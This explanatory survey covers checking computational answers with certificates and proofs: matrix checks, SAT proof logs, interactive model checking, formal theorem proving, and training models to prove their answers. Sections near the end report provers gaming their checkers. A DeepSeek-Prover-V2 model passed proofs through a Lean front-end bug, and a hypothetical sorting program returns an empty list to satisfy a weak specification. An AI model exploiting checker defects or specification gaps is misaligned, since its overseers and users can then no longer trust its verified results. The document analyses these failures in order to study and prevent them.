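Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan studied checkers for programs that output an answer without a certificate. These checkers use randomness and may rerun the program on other inputs to see whether the results are consistent. Rūsiņš Freivalds had already found a test that needs only the answer.

Suppose a prover claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones, computes Br, then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If C is correct, the two are always equal.

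If C has a single wrong entry, the test catches it whenever r has a 1 in that entry's column, which happens half the time. More errors don't lower this chance. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, some row of D has a nonzero entry d in some column j. With the other coordinates of r fixed, that row's entry in Dr differs by d between r_j = 0 and r_j = 1, so at most one of these choices makes it zero. The test therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most one half. The prover must send C before it learns r, or it could choose errors that cancel.

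Checking the product of two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices with one random vector takes three matrix-vector products, or about 3 × 10^8 multiplications. Computing the product by the schoolbook method takes 10^12. Forty such checks, each with a new random vector, reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to at most 2^−40, about one in a trillion, and take 1.2% as many multiplications as the schoolbook method. The prover only has to compute and send the product.

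*Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (Dumas, 2018) compares Freivalds' test with a general doubly efficient protocol on matrices with 2,048 rows and columns. With the general protocol, the server took 18.23 seconds to compute the product and the client took 2.89 seconds to check it. With Freivalds' test, the times were 0.65 and 0.01 seconds. Checking the product with the general protocol took longer than computing it did with Freivalds' test. A check designed for one task may be hundreds of times faster than a general method, though a general method can apply to far more tasks.

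The test also extends to other problems that are solved using matrix multiplication. The prover records every matrix product it computes, and the verifier runs the same algorithm but tests those products instead of computing them. One motive for this work was a 2007 calculation of the rank of a matrix with about 1.9 million rows. It used a randomised method that could have given a wrong answer, and it took 1,050 days of processor time, so few people would repeat it just to check the result.

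### Proofs that a formula has no solution

A *SAT solver* is a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of clauses. Engineers use SAT solvers to look for faults in circuits and software, and mathematicians use them to settle questions with a very large but finite number of cases. If the solver finds a solution, the verifier checks that each clause holds. If the solver finds no solution, it has to prove that none exists.

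Modern solvers do this with a log. When a solver tries some values and reaches a contradiction, it works out a new clause that rules out the same mistake elsewhere. It writes each new clause to the log, and the log ends with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes how AI agents can build verified checkers for untrusted solvers, gives an example with four clauses:

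1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The log needs two more lines:

5. x, with the hint "1, 2". If x were false, clause 1 would force y to be true, and clause 2 would then fail.
6. The empty clause, with the hint "5, 3, 4". Clause 5 forces x to be true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 fails.

The hints list the clauses the checker should use, in order. In the older *DRAT* format, which has no hints, the checker has to search for the right clauses among possibly millions. With the hints in the *LRAT* format, the checker doesn't have to search, so its code can be small enough for people to prove it correct.

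Both formats also allow steps that may remove some solutions, as long as they don't remove all of them. A prover can use such a step to make an assumption without loss of generality, for instance when swapping two colours makes no difference. The steps can also introduce new variables, so the previous section's lower bound for plain resolution proofs doesn't apply to these formats.

### The largest logs

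The largest logs come from mathematics. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that nobody can split the positive whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains three numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c². The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the log filled almost 200 terabytes. They also published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild the log.

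*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second run of this proof, with a checker that had itself been proved correct. Solving the problem again took 508 days of processor time, adding hints to the log took 871, and checking took 2,608. Adding hints and checking together therefore took almost seven times as much processor time as solving the problem. The hints increased the log from 175 to 389 terabytes, but the checker never used more than 67 megabytes of memory, because it doesn't need to hold the whole log at once.

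An even larger log settled a question from the early twentieth century. Suppose we colour the numbers from 1 to n so that a, b and c never all have the same colour when a + b = c. With two colours, the largest possible n is 4. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. But then 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) showed that with five colours the largest n is 160.

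The two halves of this result have proofs of very different sizes. To show that 160 is possible, the prover sends one colour for each number, and a solver can find such a colouring in less than a minute. To show that 161 is impossible, the prover has to rule out more than 10^112 colourings. The formula has only 805 variables, but the solver needed over 14 years of processor time, and the log with hints filled 2.18 petabytes (2,180 terabytes) after compression.

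Heule made the log manageable by dividing the problem into about 10.3 million cases, which computers could solve and check separately. A 35-megabyte proof justified treating the five colours as interchangeable, and a three-gigabyte proof showed that the cases covered every possibility. Adding the hints took 20.5 years of processor time and checking took 15.6, together about two and a half times as long as the solving. The checker was again a program that had been proved correct. Only the dozen lines of code that wrote the original formula had no formal check.

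A simple verifier can still need a lot of computing time. Heule's checker is simple enough to trust and does no searching, but it takes about as much computing time as the solver. With the log, a user can trust the result without trusting the solver, but can't check a supercomputer's work on a laptop.

A checker that works well on small logs can also fail on long ones. In *Optimizing a Certified Proof Checker for a Large-Scale Computer-Generated Proof*, Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2015) checked a proof that sorting nine items takes at least 25 comparisons when the order of comparisons is fixed in advance. The proof had taken more than ten years of processor time to produce and came with 27 gigabytes of certificates. Their first verified checker finished the eight-item case in a couple of days but couldn't handle nine items. To check the nine-item proof, they had to redesign both the checker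 and its correctness proof.

### Proof logs in 2025 and 2026

Proof logs are now a normal part of SAT solving. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* requires every solver in the 2026 main track to produce one when it reports that a formula has no solution, and the organisers provide verified checkers. Checking also usually takes less time than it used to. CaDiCaL, a widely used solver, can write LRAT hints itself, and *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov et al., 2026) notes that checking its logs can now take less time than solving.

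Other kinds of solver are at an earlier stage. In a 2026 competition for *pseudo-Boolean* problems, where the conditions set limits on weighted sums of true-or-false variables, most solvers had one hour per problem. The organisers allowed logs of up to 100 gigabytes and gave the verified checker five hours, according to CRIL, the French research centre that provided the computers.

Storage is less of a problem if the checker runs alongside the solver, because the log doesn't have to be kept. A research group in Karlsruhe announced a real-time checking method for solvers that run on many machines at once and handle a series of related questions (SAtRes' *TACAS'26* (2026)).

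Some proof logs include steps that the checker accepts without proof. In *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025), an outside program adds clauses during the search to exclude candidates that the solver has already found. The log marks these clauses as "trusted additions", so the checker doesn't verify them, and an error in that program could go unnoticed. *Erdős-Gyárfás Balanced Five-Colorings* (2026) reports a stricter procedure. When its solver adds a clause because two cases are mirror images, it also records the rearrangement that turns one into the other. A separate program checks that rearrangement, though the program itself has no correctness proof.

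A company may also want to prove a result without revealing the log, which could expose the design of a chip or the methods of a commercial solver. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows the verifier that a valid proof exists while revealing almost nothing else. Karthikeyan and colleagues tested such a protocol on 510 problems from the 2002 SAT competition. With 32 gigabytes of memory, an earlier version could certify 220 of them. It ran out of memory on the rest because it had to encrypt a separate clause for every small resolution step. The new version certified 357 by handling 16 steps at a time. The team chose problems from 2002 because modern ones tend to have much larger proofs, so this kind of certification is still limited to proofs far smaller than those ordinary checkers can handle.

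### Interactive certification of model checking

In theory, tasks with very long certificates could use an interactive proof instead, as discussed in the previous section. Until recently this had little practical use, because the honest prover in the textbook protocols does far more computation than a good solver.

In 2023 Couillard, Czerner, Esparza and Majumdar largely removed that obstacle for *quantified Boolean formulas*, which contain conditions such as "for every x there is a y". Their solver stores logical functions as *binary decision diagrams*, compact charts that map the variables' values to true or false. They found that this solver computes nearly everything the prover needs to answer the verifier's questions. A 2024 protocol extended the idea to a form of resolution, but not to the methods that today's SAT solvers use.

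Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, applied the approach to *model checking*, which tests whether a system such as a circuit can ever behave in a forbidden way, or whether it always eventually does what it should. To check whether a circuit can reach a faulty state, their solver starts with the set of all faulty states. It then adds every state that leads to a state already in the set in a single step, repeating until the set stops growing. If the final set doesn't include the starting state, the circuit can't reach a fault.

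The solver then sends the verifier a list of the operations it performed, with claims such as "the last two sets are equal". The verifier doesn't repeat the operations. It checks the claims as follows:

1. It treats each set as a polynomial, using the translation from the previous section and arithmetic modulo 2^61 − 1.
2. To test whether two sets are equal, it picks a random point and asks the prover for the value of both polynomials there. Different polynomials almost never agree at a random point.
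3. It works backwards through the list, replacing each claim about a set with claims about the sets that went into it. Extra steps keep the degree of the polynomials low.
4. The remaining claims are about the original inputs, which the verifier can check itself.

The verifier's work depends on the number of operations in the list, not on how long the solver took for each one. An operation on a large diagram may take the solver a long time but adds only a few questions to the verifier's work.

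Czerner and colleagues tested the program on problems from a 2025 hardware competition and kept the 53 it could finish within 15 minutes. Solving and proving together took on average twice as long as solving alone. The verifier took at most 3.6 seconds and was on average 33 times faster than the prover. The chance of accepting a false result was at most about one in four million.

Interactive proofs can work in practice, but the solver was on average 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker that produces no proof. This is partly because the protocol doesn't yet support a shortcut that speeds up NuSMV. On some problems, which had long lists of quick operations, the verifier took almost as long as the prover. In the worst case, the list can grow exponentially.

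Working backwards requires the prover to keep all its diagrams until the end, which can take a lot of memory. Czerner and colleagues therefore also designed a version that works forwards and discards diagrams along the way. But in that version the prover learns the random numbers before it has committed to its answers, so it could cheat by remembering them, as in the sum-check example. The forward version is sound only if the prover forgets each question once it has answered. That is a reasonable assumption for a program that may have bugs and whose code anyone can inspect, but an AI model that can keep notes would need the backward version.

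### Formal proofs in mathematics and software

For a long time, the main burden of a formal proof was writing it. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, quotes a 2008 estimate that formalizing one textbook page took a week. A 2014 estimate was that an expert could formalize half a page to a page in a long, uninterrupted day. The odd-order theorem, a famous theorem in algebra, had a 255-page proof, and its formal version has more than 150,000 lines and 15 authors.

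Bernstein argues that such figures make the work look harder than it has become. He wrote formal proofs for four of his own papers and spent a few weeks on each, while the rest of the research took about a year in total. Two of the proofs have 2,150 and 9,951 lines, and he found length a poor guide to the time needed. The time depends heavily on what other people have already formalised. For two more papers, he estimates that formalising the missing background alone would take a few months each.

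With AI models, producing a very long formal proof can now take mainly computing time instead of years of human work. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, is more than 100 times as long as the formal proof of the odd-order theorem.

Formal proofs about software have the same structure but are harder to start, because someone first has to translate the program into the proof assistant's language and specify exactly what it should do. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach note in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) that two landmark projects, the operating-system kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert, each took many person-years. The original seL4 proof had about 200,000 lines for fewer than 9,000 lines of code.

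Klaus and colleagues tried to reduce this effort for cryptographic code written in Rust. Their tools translate the code into Lean, people write the specification, and AI systems search for the proofs. In February 2026, a system called Aleph proved two theorems about a short function that controls how fast a protocol shrinks its data. One is that the function's result never exceeds a set maximum, and the other is that the protocol never shrinks the data past its target size.

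AI did well on simple arithmetic and on proofs that follow the branches of a program. People still had to find *loop invariants*, which are facts that stay true each time a loop repeats, and to prove some algebraic identities. Klaus and colleagues point out that two theorems are a small sample, and they expect the division of work between people and AI to change. It probably has already, since AI models have now proved much harder theorems. But writing the specification involves deciding what the software is for, as well as searching for a proof.

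### Tasks with no practical proof

Some answers have no proof that anyone could use, for different reasons.

Optimal play in chess has an exact definition, so the question "Can White force a win from here?" has a correct answer, but no available prover has the resources to prove it. A forced checkmate in three moves can be proved by listing every case. The opponent replies only twice, with about 30 legal moves each time, so the list has about 900 lines of play. With ten replies, it would need about 6 × 10^14. An interactive proof would be far shorter, but nobody knows a fast way for an honest prover to produce it.

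Proofs about perfect play are practical for some games simpler than chess. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, using computations that began in 1989. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, while chess has more than 10^40. Beating every human is evidence that a chess program's moves are strong, but it doesn't prove that they are the best.

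If a model predicts who will win an election next year, no calculation from today's data can settle whether it is right, because the election hasn't happened yet. A verifier can check that the model's probabilities add up to 100%, or that it applied a given statistical method correctly to given data. Checking the forecast itself requires waiting for the election, and even then one result is weak evidence of whether "70% likely" was a good estimate. Even a long record of good forecasts, like a benchmark score, only measures the model's average performance.

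Literary quality has no specification. A program can check that a sonnet has fourteen lines and follows a rhyme scheme, but nobody has written a definition of a good sonnet that readers would accept in place of their own judgement. Soundness requires a verifier to reject wrong answers, so it has no meaning without a function that defines which answers are correct. More computing power would help with chess, where the correct answer is defined, but not with judging sonnets.

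### The tasks compared

| Task | Extra cost of making the proof | Length | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal solution of a linear program | small, since solvers usually find the multipliers anyway | one number for each limit | one pass through the problem, in exact arithmetic |
| Product of two matrices, n = 10,000 | none | nothing beyond the product | 1.2% of the schoolbook work, for an error of 2^−40 |
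| Formula with a solution | none | one value for each variable | one pass through the clauses |
| Pythagorean triples (no solution) | 871 processor-days, after 508 to solve | 389 terabytes | 2,608 processor-days |
| Schur number five (no solution) | 20.5 processor-years, after 14 to solve | 2.18 petabytes, compressed | 15.6 processor-years |
| Model checking with iSMC | about as much again as solving, with a solver 5.84 times slower than NuSMV | a list of operations, plus short answers to questions | at most 3.6 seconds in tests |
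| Theorems in a research paper | a few weeks of one person's time in Bernstein's cases | thousands of lines, or 17 million for the Riemann hypothesis | machine time only, within a day for the Riemann hypothesis |
| Correctness of a large program | many person-years for seL4 and CompCert, with AI now doing part of the work | about 200,000 lines for seL4 | machine time only |
| Best move in chess | far too high, except in simple positions | grows exponentially with the number of moves if written out | short in principle, with an interactive proof |
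| Forecast | no proof possible in advance | – | only after the event |
| Literary quality | no specification to prove | – | – |

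## How are models trained to prove their answers, and how often do they succeed?

Even when a task has short proofs that are quick to check, a model has to learn to produce them. Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In *Transcript Learning*, the model imitates exchanges that ended with the verifier accepting. In *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback*, the model generates its own proofs and learns from the ones the verifier accepts. Both methods are meant to raise the model's verifiability, the probability that the verifier accepts its answer. Neither changes the verifier, so bad training leads to more rejections but doesn't weaken soundness.

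### Transcript Learning

A transcript records the prover's answer, the verifier's questions and the prover's replies. The gcd verifier asks no questions, so the transcript for 212 and 159 is just "53, 1, −1". Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw an input from the distribution μ and obtain a transcript for it that the verifier accepts.
2. Go through the transcript one token (a digit or short piece of text) at a time. For each token that the prover wrote, compute the probability that the model would have written it, given everything before it.
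3. Adjust the model's parameters slightly so that these tokens become more likely.

The method maximises the *agreement* A(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. This is the probability that the model, facing the same questions, gives exactly the answer and replies in the accepted transcript. For a single transcript it is the product of the token probabilities, α₁ × α₂ × …. Its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest as the parameters change, is

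(α₁ × α₂ × …) × (∇ log α₁ + ∇ log α₂ + …).

Each update moves the parameters a little in this direction. Ordinary language-model training uses only the sum. The product in front of it makes the steps larger for transcripts the model is already likely to write.

Agreement can't exceed verifiability, because the verifier accepts whenever the model reproduces an accepted transcript. But agreement can be lower when a problem has more than one valid proof. For example, the coefficients −2 and 3 also prove that the gcd of 212 and 159 is 53, since −424 + 477 = 53. If the model sends them, the verifier accepts, even though they don't match the training transcript.

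The method needs a supply of accepted transcripts. If an efficient honest prover exists, as in the doubly efficient protocols described earlier, the trainer can run it on each input. Otherwise, the trainer may be able to start with a proof and construct a question that it answers. Amit and colleagues give an example from cryptography, where a user needs a prime p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is hard for a large p, but the trainer can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. For example, 2, 3 and 7 multiply to 42, and 43 is prime. However, a model trained on such examples may learn patterns specific to the procedure that generated them and do worse on other questions.

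### When Transcript Learning provably works

Amit and colleagues prove a convergence bound for Transcript Learning under four assumptions:

- The agreement is a concave function of the parameters. It is then like a landscape with a single hill, where small uphill steps can't end on a lower peak.
- The gradient of each token's log-probability has length at most L.
- Some setting of the parameters, at a distance of less than B from the starting point, has an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.
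- The prover sends at most C tokens.

If training uses at least 4C²B²L²/ε² transcripts, the model's expected verifiability is at least 1 − ε. The proof treats each update as a noisy uphill step of length at most CL. By a standard theorem, N such steps come within BCL/√N of the best agreement, on average. With that many transcripts, this shortfall is at most ε/2. The best setting may fall short of 1 by up to another ε/2, so the total shortfall is at most ε.

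The bound on the number of examples grows with the square of the proof's length, so a proof twice as long may need four times as many. This is another reason to prefer short proofs, which also take less work to check.

Amit and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't satisfy the concavity assumption in general. The assumption can't hold for every setting of the parameters unless the agreement is constant, because agreement is a probability and a concave function that varies must eventually fall below zero. At best, it holds in a region that contains all the settings training passes through. The theorem therefore shows what makes learning easier or harder, but it can't be used to predict how many examples a real model needs.

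### Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback

This method needs no transcripts from an honest prover:

1. Draw an input from μ and let the model generate an answer.
2. Run the verifier's side of the exchange, and let the model reply to each question.
3. If the verifier accepts, make every token that the model wrote slightly more likely. If it rejects, change nothing.

The objective is the verifiability itself. Its gradient is the average, over inputs and exchanges, of

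Acc × (∇ log α₁ + ∇ log α₂ + …),

where Acc is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects, and each α is the probability that the model gave to a token it wrote. Any valid proof now counts, including −2 and 3 in the example above.

Amit and colleagues modelled the method on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences provide the reward. Consulting a verifier takes far fewer resources than consulting a person, but the verifier gives only one bit of information at the end of the exchange, which doesn't show the model which step went wrong. If a model proves only one answer in a million, it needs about a million attempts for a single update. The trainer can solve this by using Transcript Learning until the model succeeds reasonably often, then switching to verifier feedback. Amit and colleagues have no convergence bound for learning from verifier feedback.

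### The gcd experiment

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on the gcd task with a 6.3-million-parameter transformer, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it from scratch on pairs of integers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no proofs | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
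| Transcript Learning with annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain Transcript Learning, the model gave valid proofs far less often than correct answers because the coefficients are harder to produce. The gcd of two numbers is usually small, while the coefficients can have several digits, and one wrong digit makes the proof invalid.

An *annotated* transcript adds the working. Take 46 and 39, whose gcd is 1, with coefficients −11 and 13. A model trained on plain transcripts has to write −11 and 13 immediately after the answer. The annotation first lists steps from the extended Euclidean algorithm:

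- 46 = 1 × 39 + 7
- 39 = 5 × 7 + 4
- 7 = 1 × 4 + 3
- 4 = 1 × 3 + 1

It also records the coefficient of 46 in each remainder's formula, in this case 1, −5, 6 and −11. Each entry takes only a little arithmetic on the entries before it, so the model can replace one hard step with several easy ones. A simple program then removes the intermediate steps and sends only the two coefficients to the verifier, which runs the same check as before.

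The annotations stopped after a fixed number of steps, even when the algorithm needed more. Amit and colleagues estimated how often the algorithm finishes within that limit. Every model proved its answers more often than that, so the models did more than copy the steps they had seen.

Correctness stayed near 99% because the model writes its answer before the working and the proof, so it bases the answer only on the two input numbers, as the version without proofs does. Verifier feedback can also improve the answers, because a wrong gcd never earns a reward, but only about 1% of them were wrong to begin with. The small differences between the three proof-producing models are within the sampling error of a 1,000-pair test.

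The base used to write the numbers also mattered a little. The main experiment used base 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, because earlier work had found that transformers learn gcds best in a base with many prime factors. In a separate test with 68 bases, verifiability was a few percentage points higher for bases with more prime factors.

Verifier feedback was the slowest method. It took four million iterations, or more than a month on one graphics processor, while each annotated run took about 75 minutes. Its starting model had a verifiability below 50% and was weaker than the one in the table's second row, so the gain was larger than it appears in the table. Trainers have little reason to use this method for gcds, because the Euclidean algorithm can generate as many worked proofs as they want. It is more useful for tasks that have no such algorithm available.

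### Formal theorem provers

Each of these models proves answers to only one kind of question, which Amit and colleagues list as a limitation. Using a proof assistant largely removes this limitation, because Lean's kernel, for example, can check a proof of any statement written in Lean.

Developers train theorem provers with much the same two methods, imitation and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, first learned by imitation. A general model split difficult theorems into smaller goals, a small prover proved these, and DeepSeek combined the results into complete proofs for the new model to learn from. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for proofs that Lean accepted. In *expert iteration*, a method between these two, the model attempts many theorems, and the developers add the proofs that pass the verifier's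 check to its training data.

Mistral AI's July 2026 announcement, *Leanstral 1.5*, describes a similar sequence for the company's prover of the same name. During reinforcement learning, the model worked in two settings. In one, it tried to prove or disprove a given statement, using Lean's error messages to revise its attempt until it succeeded or ran out of budget. In the other, it edited files and inspected unfinished goals, as a programmer would. The error messages give the model far more information than the single bit in Amit and colleagues' method, though success still depends on the final check.

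### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The same scheme also trains general reasoning models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks each answer and returns the reward. Amit and colleagues consider this an implementation of their method, with an added penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) say this kind of training has driven the recent progress of reasoning models.

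But many models trained this way don't prove anything to their users. For a maths question, the program often just compares the final answer with an answer key, and for code it runs a set of tests. This training improves the model's average accuracy, but when a user later asks a new question, the user, like Bob with his 42, has no key to check the answer against. If the reward comes from a proof checker instead, the user can run the same checker on the new answer.

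### Benchmark results in late 2026

PutnamBench contains 672 problems from the Putnam Competition, a North American contest for undergraduates in which the median score is typically zero. In spring 2025, DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 49 of the 658 problems then in the benchmark, with up to 1,024 attempts at each. Leanstral 1.5 solved 587 in July 2026. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's system solved all 672 in August, after correcting mistakes in the formal statements of 28. *Numina Fuse* (2026) notes that five systems had reported perfect scores by the end of September.

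Now that PutnamBench has been solved, harder tests are more informative. Lean runs a public leaderboard called lean-eval, which mostly uses difficult theorems that already have a published proof in ordinary mathematical language. In June 2026 ByteDance's Seed Prover led with 45 problems solved. By late November Axiom Prover led with 264, and Lean lists the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a recent major result in geometry, among the problems it solved. The organisers keep adding problems, which may explain part of the increase.

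| Benchmark | Problems | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | school level to International Mathematical Olympiad | 100% (Leanstral 1.5) | July 2026 |
| PutnamBench | undergraduate competition | 672 of 672 (Aleph and four others) | August–September 2026 |
| FATE-H | graduate algebra | 87% (Leanstral 1.5) | July 2026 |
| FATE-X | PhD-level algebra | 34% (Leanstral 1.5) | July 2026 |
| lean-eval | hard theorems, mostly with known proofs | 264 solved (Axiom Prover) | November 2026 |

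Success rates are much lower when nobody knows a proof. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri (2026) reports that an AI agent settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, or 2.5%. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, or 9%. These results date from May 2026, so current systems would probably do better.

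All these scores depend on how much computation the prover may use. Mistral AI gave Leanstral eight attempts at each PutnamBench problem and varied the length of each attempt. Leanstral solved 44 problems with 50,000 tokens per attempt, 244 with 200,000, 493 with a million, and 587 with four million. Aleph called Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem, and 37,061 times for one problem. Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph took an average of just over six hours per problem, at an average cost of about $74.

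### What many attempts do to the guarantee

Aleph called the Lean proof checker about 1.7 million times in its run on PutnamBench, and training a prover can take far more calls. The more calls there are, the more chances the checker has to accept something false.

Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, and uses fresh random questions each time. If the prover makes n attempts with wrong answers, the chance that at least one passes is at most

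1 − (1 − s)ⁿ,

which is never more than n × s. With s = 2^−40 and a million attempts, this is less than one in a million. With s = 1% and only 100 attempts, it is about 63%. An error rate that seems acceptable for a single answer can therefore be far too high for a model that keeps trying until something passes.

A few more rounds of questions correct for this. If each round halves the risk, doubling the number of attempts requires only one more round, and a million attempts require 20 more.

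Training may teach a model to give the wrong answers that pass most often, but their chance of passing is still at most s.

### Random errors and fixed defects

The calculation accounts for the chance that random questions fail to expose an invalid proof, but not for mistakes in the verifier's design or code. If a bug makes the verifier accept a certain kind of invalid proof, it will do so every time, so repeating the check doesn't help. The running program's soundness error is then 1, whatever its designers proved about the intended version.

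Lean's kernel uses no randomness, so if it and the software around it work correctly, 1.7 million calls add no risk. But if there is a defect, each call is another chance to trigger it. If one call in a million triggers the defect by accident, the chance of triggering it at least once in three million calls is about 95%.

Once the model has found a defect in the verifier, reinforcement learning trains it to keep exploiting that defect. The update rule makes any output the verifier accepts more likely, whether or not the proof is valid. On a theorem the model can't prove, only attempts that exploit the defect earn a reward. This can happen without any intention to deceive.

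Arunkumar and colleagues compared how random and systematic errors in a training score affect a model. They trained a small language model to explain the decisions of access-control rules, a task where they could compute the exact quality of every explanation. They then replaced the exact score with various flawed ones. Random noise in the score weakened the training. A score that was consistently too lenient about irrelevant reasons did more harm, because the model learned to pad its explanations. By the end, the lenient score had reached 0.94 out of 1, while the true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

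### A documented case: DeepSeek-Prover-V2

In theorem proving, the best-known example involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a post on a forum for Lean users, Rute (2025) reported the community's finding that at least three of the model's proofs had passed only because of a bug in the version of Lean that DeepSeek used. The bug was in the front end, which reads a proof and prepares it for the kernel. The front end sometimes failed to report that a proof was incomplete and never sent it to the kernel, so the kernel was not at fault. Newer versions of Lean had already fixed the bug.

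DeepSeek had reported, as an unexpected finding, that a smaller version of the model solved 13 Putnam problems that the larger one couldn't. Two of the three faulty proofs were Putnam solutions from this smaller version. Rute found it suspicious that its proofs often used a technique that could help trigger the bug. The smaller model's apparent new mathematical skill may partly have been skill at getting past the checker.

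Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran the smaller model on PutnamBench again and audited every proof that Lean's compiler had passed. The audit rejected 4 proofs with 32 attempts per problem and 8 with 128. When they used a more elaborate search that tried different proof plans, it rejected 11 and 19, respectively. They don't attribute these counts to the search method. But the number of rejected proofs rose with the number of attempts in both cases, as expected if the model keeps finding ways to exploit the same kind of flaw.

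The effect on DeepSeek's published scores was probably small. Rute expected the miniF2F result to change by only one problem. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) later audited all 438 miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek has released, and every one passed a strict kernel check.

A faulty checker in training does limited harm if the user has a better one that rejects the invalid proofs. The model then only proves fewer answers than its developers thought. The danger is greatest when the same checker judges both the training attempts and the final answers, because training then favours the errors that this checker misses. Another participant in Rute's discussion therefore advised developers to train with the safest available checker, even if it is slower. Mistral AI has since adopted a version of this approach for Leanstral's programming tasks, where a separate program compares the finished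 proofs with the list of theorems the model had to prove.

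## Does an accepted proof settle the question that was asked?

A proof checker works on a formal statement, but users usually begin with a question in ordinary language, which someone has to translate. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". Even the strictest procedure it describes, which uses a tool called comparator to guard against dishonest provers, relies on a person to first write the right statement in a trusted file.

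### A sorting program that returns an empty list

Suppose a company asks a model for a program that sorts lists of numbers, with a proof that it works. The specification requires that, for every input list, each number in the output is no larger than the next. The model sends a program that always returns an empty list. The checker correctly accepts its one-line proof, since an empty list has no neighbouring numbers that could be in the wrong order.

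The specification must also include the condition that every number occurs as often in the output as in the input. For the input 3, 1, 3, the empty list now fails, as does 1, 3, which is missing a 3. Only 1, 3, 3 passes. A list of numbers has only one arrangement in ascending order, so the two conditions together determine the output.

The conditions in the specification don't limit how the program sorts the list. A program that tries every arrangement until it finds one in order meets them, but for 20 different numbers it could take 77 years at a billion arrangements per second. The specification also lets the program use any amount of memory, or send a copy of the list to a stranger. If the company later sorts customer records by surname, the conditions no longer determine the output, because people with the same surname can appear in any order.

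We can add this kind of error to the accuracy bound for self-proving models, in which b is the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer and s is the soundness error. Let m be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer that meets the written specification but not the intended one. Then

Pr[the answer is right for the intended question] ≥ b − s − m.

For the empty-list program, b is 1 and s is 0, but m is close to 1 because the program sorts only the empty list correctly. Asking more random questions reduces s but does not change m.

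### Statements that are too weak

Some AI solutions to open problems have proved less than people first thought. In November 2025 Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Problem 124 on a website of Paul Erdős's questions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, commented in the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025) that Erdős had asked two versions of the problem. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which appeared in two little-known problem collections from 1997. Its proof apparently had no bearing on the harder one, which came from a 1996 paper.

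*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) counts this as a mistake in the formal statement. Bloom places the problem earlier, because the formal statement matched a question Erdős had asked, and speculated that Erdős may have miswritten it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the Google DeepMind collection of formal statements that Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, worked from. It mentions a translation error that added an unintended hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't rely on that hypothesis.

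In May 2026, an AI agent settled 9 of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, but it solved fewer than nine problems. The nine statements come from only seven problems, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). The agent clearly solved four of the seven. A fifth now counts as solved, but the answer depends on what Erdős meant by "density". The other two were still open in September 2026, because the agent had settled two of the three parts of one and only a variant of the other.

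Sometimes nobody knows which version of a problem was intended. The website's wording of Erdős Problem 728 was vague, and the first AI proof settled one reading of it. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how Aristotle then proved another version on 6 January 2026, after which people accepted the problem as solved.

### Wrong definitions

A statement can also look right but use a term that has a different meaning in Lean. Lean gives a value to some operations that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. With natural numbers, which can't be negative, 2 − 3 equals 0, and 2 divided by 0 also equals 0. So a − b + b = a is not always true for natural numbers in Lean, since 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3 rather than 2.

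Other mistakes involve the wrong mathematical object. *h1* (2026), which describes a theorem prover of the same name, lists eight targets from a collection of open problems that the prover proved. Two of the formal statements had to be corrected first. One was about a property of a network, but the conjecture was about the network's complement, which has links exactly where the original has none.

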